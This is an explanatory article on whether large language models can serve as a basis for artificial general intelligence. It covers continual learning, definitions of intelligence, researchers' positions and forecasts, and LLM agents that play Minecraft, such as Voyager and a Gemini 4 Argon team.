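# Can large language models be a basis for artificial general intelligence, and what do survival games such as Minecraft test?

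## Language models, general intelligence and survival games

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers first train to predict text. They now usually train it on images and by trial and error as well. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means an AI system that is competent across the range of tasks that people can do or learn. Researchers disagree about whether LLMs can lead to AGI, and some have proposed testing this in survival games such as Minecraft.

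Definitions of AGI differ, so two people can agree about everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra itself meets the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

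The question matters for catastrophic risk because the answer affects forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive and which evidence should change those forecasts. For instance, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* treats the labs' heavy spending on expert-written training examples as a reason to expect AGI slightly later, since the need for them suggests that the models still lack the core of learning.

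### How developers make a language model, and what stays fixed

An LLM's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit in the network influences the others. The weights start out random. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the right token slightly more probable. Over enough text, the network learns a great deal besides grammar, because predicting the next line of a chemistry textbook well requires some knowledge of chemistry.

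OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Some of the audio and video was in the form of transcripts and captions.

Pretraining produces a network that is good at continuing text but not especially good at doing what a user wants. Developers therefore train it further with reinforcement learning: the model produces an answer, something scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. At first the scores came mostly from people's preferences, but increasingly they come from automatic checks in practice environments called gyms, where the task is to write code that runs or a proof that holds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how reasoning models learn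 through reinforcement to write a long chain of thought before they answer, try different strategies and catch their own mistakes.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by a large team of researchers, found that improvements increasingly come from work done after the initial training, called pretraining. But models still get most of their knowledge from pretraining, as the AI news publication Transformer notes in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, and the later stage mostly refines how they reason with that knowledge.

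Once the company releases the model, its weights stay fixed. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that a user who praises a model during a chat doesn't change them. The model receives the conversation so far with every new message and adapts its output to it, which researchers call in-context learning. The adaptation lasts only while the text remains in the input. A chatbot that seems to remember someone from last month has notes in a separate database, and software adds the relevant ones to the input.

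Companies have reasons to freeze a model's weights. A network that trains on something new tends to lose what it learned before. Researchers first saw this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. A model that updated on every user's feedback would also be easy to corrupt.

The freeze applies to one model, though, not to a product line. OpenAI lists people's use of ChatGPT and of Codex, its coding agent, among the sources that Astra's training could draw on, subject to privacy settings. A later model can therefore learn from this year's chats, but only if a company collects the data and runs the training. In continual learning, the ability at the centre of the dispute, an agent by contrast gains new skills while it acts, keeps them, and builds further skills on them.

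The name "language model" is now somewhat inaccurate. The systems of 2026 also take in pictures, and much of their recent progress comes from rewards for correct results rather than from imitating text. People also usually run the network inside a harness, the software that gives a model observations, tools, memory and a way to act.

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes a harness in which Google's Gemini 4 Argon never sees the game's screen. The model writes a short program, such as one that walks to a certain spot and mines all the iron nearby. The harness runs the program in the game and returns text giving the player's position, health and inventory, or the error that stopped the program. The agent keeps notes in a memory that outlasts any one stretch of work. When the accumulated text grows too long, the agent condenses it, and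 it is instructed to save anything it must keep first. Some harnesses add a skill library, a store of programs that the agent has written and can find and reuse later.

The name "language model" still fits the output. OpenAI describes the system that Astra's training data should produce as a "text-output model with multimodal understanding". But text that runs as a program can move a body around a world, so such a system is no longer limited to conversation.

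### Four meanings of "basis"

The claim that LLMs can be a basis for AGI could be any of these:

1. **Scaling alone.** A larger LLM, with more data and more computing power, becomes AGI without any other change.
2. **The LLM as core.** The LLM does the reasoning, ordinary software supplies memory and tools, and the whole system is AGI.
3. **The LLM as one component.** AGI needs an LLM together with other parts that do some of the reasoning themselves.
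4. **The LLM as a stepping stone.** A different design replaces the LLM, which has helped people get that far.

Most of the famous criticisms of LLMs are criticisms of relying on scaling alone. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, said before he left the company, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." Yang (2026), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* on the Chinese site DoNews, recounts one of his arguments, which compares the amount of data in text with the amount a child takes in by sight. Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 or 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or a little under 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries some 2 megabytes a second to the brain, which makes about 115 terabytes. A small child has therefore taken in as much raw data through the eyes alone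 as the largest models get from text, and LeCun concludes that training on text will never be enough for human-level AI.

LeCun's calculation is right, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Most of what reaches the eye in one second repeats the second before, and children born blind still develop general intelligence. The labs also no longer train on text alone. A million hours of video is more than sixty times the waking life of LeCun's four-year-old. He could fairly reply that reading a caption is not the same as seeing, and OpenAI describes its audiovisual material as "used through captions, transcripts, metadata, or related text representations". It is therefore hard to judge how much of his argument about text-only models applies to Astra. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling in general is about to stop working.

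The case for an LLM as the core of a larger system is easier to make, because the weights no longer have to hold everything. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects that companies can get something indistinguishable from human continual learning just by continuing to scale whole systems. Transformer, which quotes him, compares a deployed model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and so tattoos clues on his skin. The case depends mainly on whether good enough notes can replace memory, which experiments can settle. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds that LLMs could transform the world even if they stayed at about their current level and never learned continually. That may well be true, but a system could transform the economy and still fall short of AGI.

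Yuan Cao, who left Google DeepMind to co-found the startup Unreasonable Labs, sees the LLM as one of several components. He compares it to a very dense net in which more data and parameters make the mesh finer but always leave some holes. He argues that an LLM can recombine what it has stored, but that truly new concepts need a symbolic part, a structure of explicit concepts and rules that can keep changing after training.

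His evidence so far is thin. The company says that its platform, when an engineer asked for a sheet both strong and flexible, came up with a layered lattice modelled on a butterfly's wing. Transformer's writer and editor each gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary LLM, and got something similar that looked passable to them. (They are not engineers, and scientists had been publishing on butterfly-wing lattices for decades.)

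The line between a core and a component is blurry. An LLM is still the core when the system adds a database that only returns what the LLM stored there, but not when it adds a symbolic program that forms its own concepts.

Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun regards LLMs as a dead end and has based his startup, AMI Labs, on world models, which are internal models that predict how an environment will respond to actions. LeCun's version compresses what it observes into an abstract state, leaving out unimportant detail, and makes predictions at that level instead of predicting individual words or pixels. A robot running one such system, Meta's V-JEPA 2, learned to move previously unseen objects on command.

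David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, has a startup called Ineffable Intelligence that aims to develop intelligence through trial and error, without human data. His earlier program AlphaZero similarly learned to beat the best chess software without studying human games. Such training produces a policy, a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does next.

Both men assume that an LLM cannot develop the missing piece by itself, but the evidence on world models is mixed. In 2022 researchers trained a small LLM only on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found that its internal activity represented the board. Other researchers trained models to predict driving directions in New York City. The models made almost no errors, but their internal map was full of impossible routes. The proposed replacements for LLMs aren't ready. The head of one world-model company,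 Odyssey, describes today's general-purpose world models as "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", after OpenAI's small language model of 2019. Transformer thinks it increasingly likely that LLMs will cross some threshold of general intelligence before another approach can overtake them. LLMs could also be a stepping stone to general intelligence if they do the research that finds their successor.

A person can consistently believe that scaling LLMs alone won't produce AGI and that an LLM could be the core of a system that does. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, says that existing techniques might scale up to AGI with some innovation, and that there is about an even chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. When an LLM plays a game through a harness that stores its notes and runs its programs, the result is direct evidence about whether an LLM can be the core of a general system,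 but very weak evidence about what an LLM can do on its own.

### Minecraft's survival mode

A survival world is a simulated world in which an agent must stay alive while it gathers, crafts, builds and explores. Minecraft, the best known, has sold more than 425 million copies. According to its official site, the game has no one specific goal.

Minecraft's landscape is made of one-metre cubes of materials such as earth, wood, stone, ore and water. The player can dig up most of them and place them elsewhere. The rules are the same in every world, but software generates new terrain for each one, so the map almost never repeats.

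In Minecraft's survival mode, the player starts with no items and has to manage health and hunger, each measured on a bar of up to 20 points. Attacks, burns, long falls and staying underwater too long all reduce health. When the hunger bar is at 18 or above, health slowly recovers. At 6 or below, the player can't sprint. At zero, the player begins to starve, although starvation can't kill on the Easy setting.

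A full day and night in Minecraft take twenty minutes, and zombies, skeletons and giant spiders appear in the dark, along with creepers, which sneak up and explode. The player needs shelter by nightfall, so the game's beginner's guide calls the first day "a race against time". The player starts by punching trees for wood, then turns the wood into planks and makes a crafting table from four of them. A player who dies reappears at the starting point, or at the last bed they slept in, but everything they carried stays where they died and vanishes after five minutes.

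Progress in Minecraft follows a technology tree, in which each tool lets the player obtain the next. A player who doesn't find or trade for pickaxes has to make them in the order given by Tynker, a coding site for children: wood, stone, iron, then diamond. A wooden pickaxe can mine stone, but iron ore, which the player smelts in a furnace, needs at least a stone one. Diamond ore, deep underground, needs at least an iron pickaxe, and obsidian, a hard black rock, needs a diamond one.

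Players need obsidian to frame the portal to the Nether, an underworld of lava and fire. A player with a bucket can form the frame in place by pouring water over lava, which turns it into obsidian. Digital Citizen's *How To Beat Minecraft* says that players must go through the Nether to finish the game, but that diamonds are optional, though they make the later stages safer. Mining a diamond and finishing the game are therefore partly different tasks for an agent.

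In the Nether, the player must find a fortress and kill blazes, flying monsters that drop burning rods. Powder from the rods, combined with pearls from tall teleporting creatures called Endermen, makes eyes of ender. An eye thrown into the air drifts towards the nearest stronghold, an underground ruin with a portal that takes twelve eyes. The portal leads to the End, a group of islands where the Ender Dragon lives. Ten crystals on stone pillars heal the dragon until the player destroys them. Faldor and colleagues count thirteen dependent steps from bare hands to the dragon's defeat, and their team of AI agents defeated it in 2026. Beating Minecraft usually means killing the dragon, because that sets off the closing credits. The player then returns to the same world and, as Digital Trends notes, can keep playing.

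Estimates of how long this takes a person vary widely. Digital Citizen estimates two to six hours for most players. Faldor and colleagues cite a median of 45 hours from the site HowLongToBeat, and a record of under seven minutes on a random map. Much of this variation must come from whether players know what to do, since they are unlikely to discover by chance that a pearl and some powder can be used to find a buried portal. People usually look this up, but an LLM often doesn't need to, because its training data included the same guides. Gemini 4 Argon started its run with a great deal of this prior knowledge, which is what a model knows about a task before the test begins.

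## The argument that general competence requires continual learning

A player who has read the guides can show a lot of skill at Minecraft without learning much from the game. Some researchers think that general intelligence is mainly the ability to pick up skills that nobody supplied in advance, and that LLMs don't have enough of it. Their argument has five steps:

1. A generally competent agent can become competent at an open-ended range of tasks.
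2. No training set covers that range.
3. The agent therefore has to learn while it acts, and build on what it learns.
4. A model with fixed weights can't do this well enough.
5. An LLM alone is therefore not a basis for AGI.

The conclusion counts only against relying on scaling alone, and it wouldn't apply to an LLM whose weights developers kept updating while it worked. The argument also rests on the unstated assumption that an agent's trained skills don't carry over well enough to tasks outside its training set. If they did, the limits of that set wouldn't force the agent to learn on the job.

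### Three definitions of general intelligence

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter gave the best-known mathematical definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They took intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces the environment, and the sum runs over every environment a program could produce. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10. Minecraft's code takes millions of bits even when tightly compressed, so Minecraft alone would add almost nothing to the score.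 Nobody can calculate the full score, because no procedure finds the shortest program for every environment.

The definition fits the first half of the argument well. Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, and reward counts from the first move, so it can score highly only by working out the rules quickly. But the definition does not support the claim about fixed weights, because Legg and Hutter's agent is a fixed rule that takes the whole history so far and returns the next action. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest possible score without changing its rule, and it learns only because its input keeps growing. However, AIXI needs unlimited computing power, and how much a real network can learn from its input is still an open question.

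François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can buy skill. With enough built-in knowledge or enough practice data, they can get almost any score on a task they know about beforehand. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks, given its prior knowledge and experience. In simplified form:

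efficiency = (skill gained × how far the task goes beyond what the system has met) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Chollet averages this over a range of tasks and measures the quantities in bits of information, but this example uses hours because they are easier to follow. Suppose that agents A and B each obtain an iron pickaxe in 80 of 100 new Minecraft worlds. A practised for 10,000 hours and B for 10. Both began with prior knowledge worth 10 hours of practice, and the difficulty term is 1.

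- A: 0.8 ÷ (10 + 10,000) ≈ 0.00008
- B: 0.8 ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.04

The two have equal skill, but B is about 500 times as efficient. The difference matters once the game changes. Suppose someone rewrites the crafting rules twenty times, and each agent needs as much practice for every new version as it did for the original. B masters all twenty in 200 hours, while A needs 200,000, or nearly 23 years of continuous play.

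If B had read so many guides before its first game that its prior knowledge was worth 10,000 hours, its efficiency would drop to exactly A's. Similarly, an LLM plays Minecraft for a short time but has already read the guides, so its hours of play reveal little about how fast it learns unless someone can estimate how many hours of play the reading was worth. Chollet designed the ARC puzzle tests to hold prior knowledge roughly equal, and the newest of them, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions.

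Chollet's definition does not require the system to keep what it learns. An agent that learned each set of rules in ten hours and forgot it overnight would be just as efficient as B.

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Dawn Song, Christian Szegedy and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and level of its thinking. They divide this into ten abilities worth 10% each, following a standard theory of human intelligence. One of the ten is long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information from experience and keep it. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both scored zero for storage. Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long inputs as a workaround that hides this gap.

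Those totals are more than a year old and newer models would surely do better, but on this definition a model that was perfect at everything else would still score only 90%. If anything, equal weights understate the gap, because a person who could form no new memories would lose only a tenth of the marks but would be unable to hold nearly any job.

One can reject this argument from the start by defining AGI by its output. OpenAI's charter, for instance, describes systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and a company might cover most of today's work by training for it. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* takes the human advantage in learning seriously but accepts that continual learning isn't obviously necessary for any particular goal. A model may learn a new field of mathematics less efficiently than a mathematician does and still find something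 new in it. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recounts that in the autumn of 2026 an AI system took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, the most famous open problems in mathematics, without needing whatever abilities it lacked.

### How far training can reach

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026, Patel describes the labs' bet that a model will acquire general skills by learning to complete millions of checkable tasks in thousands of practice environments. One such skill is making progress on an open-ended problem for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. These skills would then carry over to work the model wasn't trained for, which matters because almost nobody believes that a training set could contain every task. Optimists expect scale to overcome the remaining obstacles,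 as it did many supposedly fundamental problems in language processing.

Patel doubts that the skills will carry over that far, partly because this kind of training needs a situation that a developer can replay. A thousand copies of a model can attempt the same programming problem from identical starting points, and the training algorithm can compare what they did. But a developer can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Patel thinks this helps explain why models improved more slowly at operating ordinary websites than at programming, even though it's easy to check whether an order went through.

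Labs can get round that by building copies of the websites, and Patel expects AI to be good at this soon. But nobody can build a faithful copy of an election, a lawsuit or a young company. The outcome takes months or years, and nobody can rerun events a thousand times with one decision changed. Patel says it is an open empirical question whether a model trained only on replayable tasks could have judged better than Lyndon Johnson how to win his 1948 Senate race in Texas.

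Patel's evidence that models' skills won't transfer to very different work is suggestive at best. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told him that a model may do worse if its developers train it on short inputs and then run it on long ones. Patel reasons that if skills don't transfer from short tasks to long ones, they are unlikely to transfer from office exercises to building a business. He admits he may be reading too much into the remark. He probably is, since a developer could presumably fix that fault by training on longer inputs. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, made the broader point on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

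Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gives a reason for continual learning that doesn't depend on how well models generalise. His "big world hypothesis", as Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises it, is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. Any agent therefore works from approximations and has to keep correcting them. Patel similarly notes that much of what a worker needs to know exists only at the workplace, so no earlier training run could contain it. Examples include how the organisation fits together, who depends on whom and what tends to go wrong.

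An agent has to learn while it acts, at least in the weak sense of taking in new information. LLMs already do that whenever they read a document. The dispute is over whether reading is enough, or whether a general agent must learn some things by updating its weights.

### Whether a long input can replace new weights

People who think a model can learn enough from its input can accept that LLMs learn very inefficiently during training. Patel puts their efficiency at a millionth of a person's. But a developer can train a model once and use it in billions of conversations, so the important measure is how quickly the trained model learns within a conversation, which has been improving. Employers often say that a new employee takes six months to become productive. If six months of experience fitted into a model's input, the model could learn the job without any change to its weights. Amodei has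 suggested that longer inputs might be enough even for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Patel's objection is partly about memory. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for every token so that it can refer back to them. Llama 3 70B, an older open model from Meta, uses about 320 kilobytes per token for this. Its weights hold about 0.075 bits for each token it read in training, which is about 35 million times less.

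Patel also estimates that an hour of video is about a million tokens. At Llama's rate, six months of full-time work recorded on video would fill around 320 terabytes, more than two thousand times the size of the model. This is the extreme case, because text takes far less space, newer designs store less per token, and a harness can condense the record, as Gemini 4 Argon's did in Minecraft.

Patel thinks condensing experience helps only if it changes the learner. People forget most of what happened at work and keep a few intuitions, and he argues that this compression is part of how they come to understand the job. He thinks written notes don't do this, and that relying on them would be like teaching the saxophone by letting a beginner try it once, having them write down what went wrong, and handing the notes to another beginner who has never touched the instrument.

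The saxophone analogy works well for physical skills but less well for much of what agents do in Minecraft. Unlike a saxophone player, an agent that plays by writing programs can save a working program and run it again exactly.

Forgetting is a less serious worry than it used to be. Developers already train LLMs in a sequence of very different stages, and *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that this couldn't work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. Larger networks forget less, partly because training on a new task changes weights that matter less to old tasks. Pretraining also reduces forgetting, especially in larger networks.

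The essay argues that LLMs are weak at cumulative learning. Someone who has learned hundreds of mathematical concepts learns the next one faster, and may understand the earlier ones better as a result. LLMs have trained on an enormous number of tasks, but they still can't be relied on to learn a new field nearly as efficiently as one might expect from that training. They often learn a task well within a single input, but there is no general method for carrying the skill over to the next input.

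Frequent retraining is another possible answer to the argument, since the product can improve even though each version has fixed weights. One could regard the whole series of models as a single learner that updates every few months, but it would learn slowly, and mostly what millions of users have in common. Patel expects that by the end of 2027 this cycle might be much shorter. Someone would work with an AI for a week and approve the result, and the developer's system would distil what the AI learned into the shared model. An LLM that worked this way would no longer have fixed weights in any useful sense. The argument's conclusion would still be true of models with fixed weights, but developers would not need to build AGI from such a model.

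### Steven Byrnes on learning how to learn

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in 2026 that a frozen model can't avoid the need for continual learning by learning how to learn. He holds continual learning to the standard of programs like AlphaZero, which start from random weights and reach expert level by changing them, with no expert to copy. Such a learner gains new ways of thinking about its world as well as new facts, and what it learns supports further learning. Byrnes says that no system of notes would let a fifteen-year-old skip the twenty years it takes to become a world expert.

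Byrnes imagines one network watching another learn. The first network plays the Atari game Breakout, starting with random moves and adjusting its weights over a million rounds of practice. The second, a transformer like nearly all LLMs, trains to predict the first network's next move. The experimenters then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play for ten million more moves. It may well imitate the first network at any stage it saw. Byrnes doubts that it would keep improving until it played far better than anything it had watched, as the first network could.

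The player stores what it learns in its weights, while the frozen transformer can store what it learns only in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes from its input. To keep improving in the same way as the player, the transformer would have to represent the player's entire changing network in those activations and compute the effects of millions of successive adjustments to that network.

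An ideal predictor that could consider every possible program would eventually find the player's learning algorithm and run it, but a transformer can only find the closest approximation it can compute. Byrnes concludes that the practical way to find out what a learning algorithm will produce is to run it with weights that change. He extends this argument to models trained by reinforcement learning, because their weights are also frozen when they act.

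Byrnes uses linear algebra as a test case for LLMs. He imagines a developer removing every trace of the subject from a model's training data and then putting several textbooks into its input. He predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books, because the subject consists of many concepts that depend on one another. For example, someone who doesn't understand matrix multiplication can't make sense of eigenvectors.

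A transformer produces each token by passing its input up a fixed stack of layers, and nothing computed in the higher layers can reach the lower ones during that pass. The number of layers therefore limits how many new ideas the model can build on top of one another before it has to output a token. A student would struggle with a set of books for weeks but find the early chapters easy by the end, whereas the model reads every page with the weights it started with.

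The most important reply is that the model can write down intermediate results. It can work out roughly what a matrix is, write an explanation, and read it back in, so a result from its last layer becomes input to its first. Over thousands of tokens, this allows far more successive steps than the model has layers. Byrnes answers that these notes are just more textbook material, and that a model that couldn't understand the good explanations of matrices already in the textbooks won't understand its own.

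His critic doubts this, because reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations that suit its own lower layers, and to detect when one isn't helping and try another. But the critic agrees that current models are bad at this and would fail the linear algebra test.

Another commenter thinks Byrnes blames imitation for a fault of the transformer. In this view, the transformer would have the limit on successive steps however it was trained, but a network that carries a large internal state from one step to the next might not. Some small experiments support this. One reader trained a recurrent network, an older design with such a state, to imitate a simple algorithm for choosing among slot machines. The training runs lasted 50 rounds, but the network kept learning successfully up to round 100.

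In *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023) trained networks to find their own methods for learning new tasks without forgetting old ones. But those networks change their own weights as they run, and the tasks were small image-classification problems. Byrnes accepts that a recurrent network could imitate a learning algorithm in principle, but he doesn't believe that training would find such a solution at a useful scale, or that anyone could afford to run it.

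Researchers have tried versions of the Breakout experiment, and in some of them the imitator learns a task faster than its teacher did. Byrnes compares this to watching a friend spend an hour finding a boss's weak point in a video game and then beating the boss in five minutes. The watcher has learned how to beat that boss but may not have learned anything about how to learn. A better test would stop the recording while the teacher was still improving and check whether the imitator went on to exceed the best performance recorded. One commenter offered a paper as a counterexample but agreed, after rechecking its graph, that it didn't show an imitator doing this.

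Another objection is that the same reasoning, ten years ago, would have ruled out things LLMs now do, such as working for eight hours in an unfamiliar codebase. Byrnes replies that this takes no learning in his sense, because someone who had read code day and night for a hundred years could do it by recombining what they already knew. His reply protects the argument, but it also means that much skilled work needs no continual learning, which is roughly what the labs are counting on.

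Byrnes is probably right that a frozen transformer of today's kind couldn't master a subject as large as linear algebra from its input alone, though nobody has run the experiment. The mathematical record of 2026 at least fits his view. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, finds very little evidence that AI systems can ask powerful questions or open up profound new fields, even as they automate proof. (Patel's answer is that they solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to.)

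How much this matters for AGI depends on which of Byrnes's examples we use as the standard. He also imagines a datacentre full of LLMs, sealed for a century, and doubts that it would produce whole new sciences as a society of human geniuses would. Hardly anyone founds a science, so that standard is too high for a system that only has to match the ordinary human range. The textbook test is fairer, because thousands of students pass it every year.

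Byrnes accepts that a system built on an LLM could learn continually. If software collected an LLM's experience and kept training the weights on it, he would count the result as a genuine learning algorithm. He doubts that it would get far, though not because of the Breakout argument.

### Positions and forecasts

Sutton accepts every step of the argument but thinks the word "continual" is redundant. "All learning is continual," he told Sequoia Capital in 2026, and he estimated that LLMs amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. In July he left Keen, the AI company of the games programmer John Carmack, to found Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that they want an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, close to what a human brain uses.

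Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting in neural networks "totally curable". He criticises the labs for training models on human data and then ending their training. According to Jin (2026), in *强化学习之父*, Sutton told a conference in Shanghai in July that this method has reached its limit, and that LLMs can't judge their own behaviour because they have no goals or rewards.

That describes pretraining better than it describes the models of 2026, whose developers reward them for correct results on a huge number of tasks. Sutton also named AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for olympiad mathematics, as evidence that learning from experience works. But AlphaProof began as a pretrained language model, so it is at least as good evidence that such learning can start from an LLM.

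Sutton's alternative is a design called OaK, for "options and knowledge". Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) outlines his design, in which every component keeps learning and the agent continually forms new abstractions. As Hu (2026) explains in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, the agent picks out features of its world, sets itself the problem of bringing each one about, and learns a skill for doing so. It can then plan in larger steps. In Minecraft, the agent might learn to get iron and then treat "get iron" as a single step. Sutton admitted that nobody can build the full design yet, and said AGI might take 5, 10 or even 20 years.

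Yann LeCun's complaint that LLMs lack a good world model differs from Sutton's. A frozen system with an excellent world model would address much of LeCun's complaint but hardly any of Sutton's. Sutton told the Shanghai audience that the industry's idea of world models as simulators of low-level physics is extremely narrow. He thinks a world model should also be able to predict things like whether taking a certain job would make someone happy.

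Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, treats the lack of continual learning as one gap among several. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He said models could not remember what they were told and were also weak at reasoning, handling images and using computers. He considered these problems difficult but tractable. On that view, the lack of continual learning is a reason to expect delay but does not prove that LLMs are the wrong foundation for AGI.

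People who reject the claim about fixed weights don't have to predict that AGI will arrive soon either. Nathan Lambert thinks that companies can get the equivalent of continual learning by scaling whole systems, but he doubts that superintelligence is close. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he predicts that models will be superhuman at some kinds of engineering within a few years. He expects this to make experiments much easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature".

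Patel's forecasts have relied on the premise more openly than anyone's, and they have changed the most. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn white-collar work on the job as easily as a person does. That December, he put human-level continual learning five to ten years away in *What are we scaling?* (2025), a narrated essay on the theme of his *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. By November 2026 he expected superintelligence by 2030 and thought it plausible as early as 2027.

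Later that month, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still said that missing learning abilities hold the models back, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. But he had changed his mind about who will supply the missing abilities.

He now argues that models could become excellent at AI research while remaining poor at most other jobs, because a program can check many of the results in AI research. They might then make as much progress in one year as was made from GPT-3 to GPT-6, and produce systems that learn as people do. On this account, today's LLMs are a step towards general intelligence, which could arrive soon even if it requires continual learning. He suggests measuring such research partly by how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen.

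Other short forecasts don't obviously depend on the premise. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) features Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027, and Ege Erdil. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. He expects AIs to be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest store for computer games, by 2027, but his median date for the full automation of work is 2040.

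## How a language model can gain and keep skills after training

An agent built on an LLM can keep what it learns in the model's input, in files outside the model, or in the model's weights. The first two work with any model, even one available only over the internet. The third requires access to the weights and further training.

### The context window and its compaction

The context window is the span of text a model can take in at once. For an agent in Minecraft, the harness fills it with instructions, the agent's earlier commands and the game's responses. If the agent hits iron ore with a wooden pickaxe and gets nothing, that failure becomes part of the input. The model can use it later without anyone labelling it or searching for it, because attention lets a transformer draw on relevant earlier tokens when it predicts the next one.

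While the information fits, this works very well. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, invented facts, such as that a metal named Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C, and asked a small open model about them. It answered 4% of the questions correctly without the fact in its input and 91% with it. (The grading was lenient: an answer counted if it contained the relevant fact, even if it didn't quite settle the question.)

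When a long run fills its context window, the agent has to compact the text into a summary, as Gemini 4 Argon did in Minecraft. The agent then loses any detail that is neither in the summary nor saved in a file. The model has to choose what to keep before it knows what it will need. A summary might mention that the agent found a lava pool but omit the coordinates, which the agent would need if it later had to make obsidian. Because later summaries condense earlier ones, a mistake can also survive long after the evidence against it is gone.

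Better rules for managing the context window help a little. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes an agent that revises those rules based on its earlier runs. On 46 long tasks, it earned an average reward of 0.448 and used 7.5 million tokens per run, compared with 0.417 and 8.6 million for the standard agent.

### How Voyager stores a skill

Files can keep information that no longer fits in the model's context window, because the harness can store far more text than the model can read at once and put only the relevant part back into the input. The text can be notes, such as the location of a village, or programs that the agent can run again. The best-known agent with a library of programs is Voyager, which Wang, Xie and colleagues presented in *VOYAGER* (2023). It used GPT-4 without changing the model's weights. GPT-4 read a description of the agent's surroundings, instead of seeing the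 game's screen, and wrote short programs that moved the agent.

Voyager uses an automatic curriculum to choose what to learn next. The harness prompts GPT-4 for a task, giving it the overall goal of discovering as many different things as possible, the agent's inventory and condition, and lists of completed and failed tasks. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, adds questions and answers about the game to the prompt. The task should be new but not too hard, so an agent that starts in a desert might collect sand and cactus before looking for iron.

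The instructions also prohibit GPT-4 from suggesting that the agent build a shelter, even at night, because the agent is supposed to keep exploring. They prohibit tasks that involve placing or planting things too, because checking the result would require a view of the screen. Voyager's curriculum therefore leaves out much of what a person does to survive.

Suppose the next task from the curriculum is "Craft 1 stone shovel". GPT-3.5 suggests in general terms how to do it, and the harness uses this suggestion to search the library for the five most relevant programs. GPT-4 receives those programs, a list of basic commands and the agent's state, and writes a function that makes the shovel. The prompt includes an instruction to keep the function generic so that later programs can use it.

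The harness then runs the function in the game. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the game's messages show that the agent needs two more planks to make sticks and two more sticks to make the shovel. GPT-4 receives these messages with its code and adds the missing steps. If the agent has fewer than two sticks, the repaired function counts its planks and, if there are too few, cuts an acacia log to make some. Programming errors also go back to GPT-4. When GPT-4 tried to craft an "acacia axe", which doesn't exist, the error message led it to craft a wooden axe instead.

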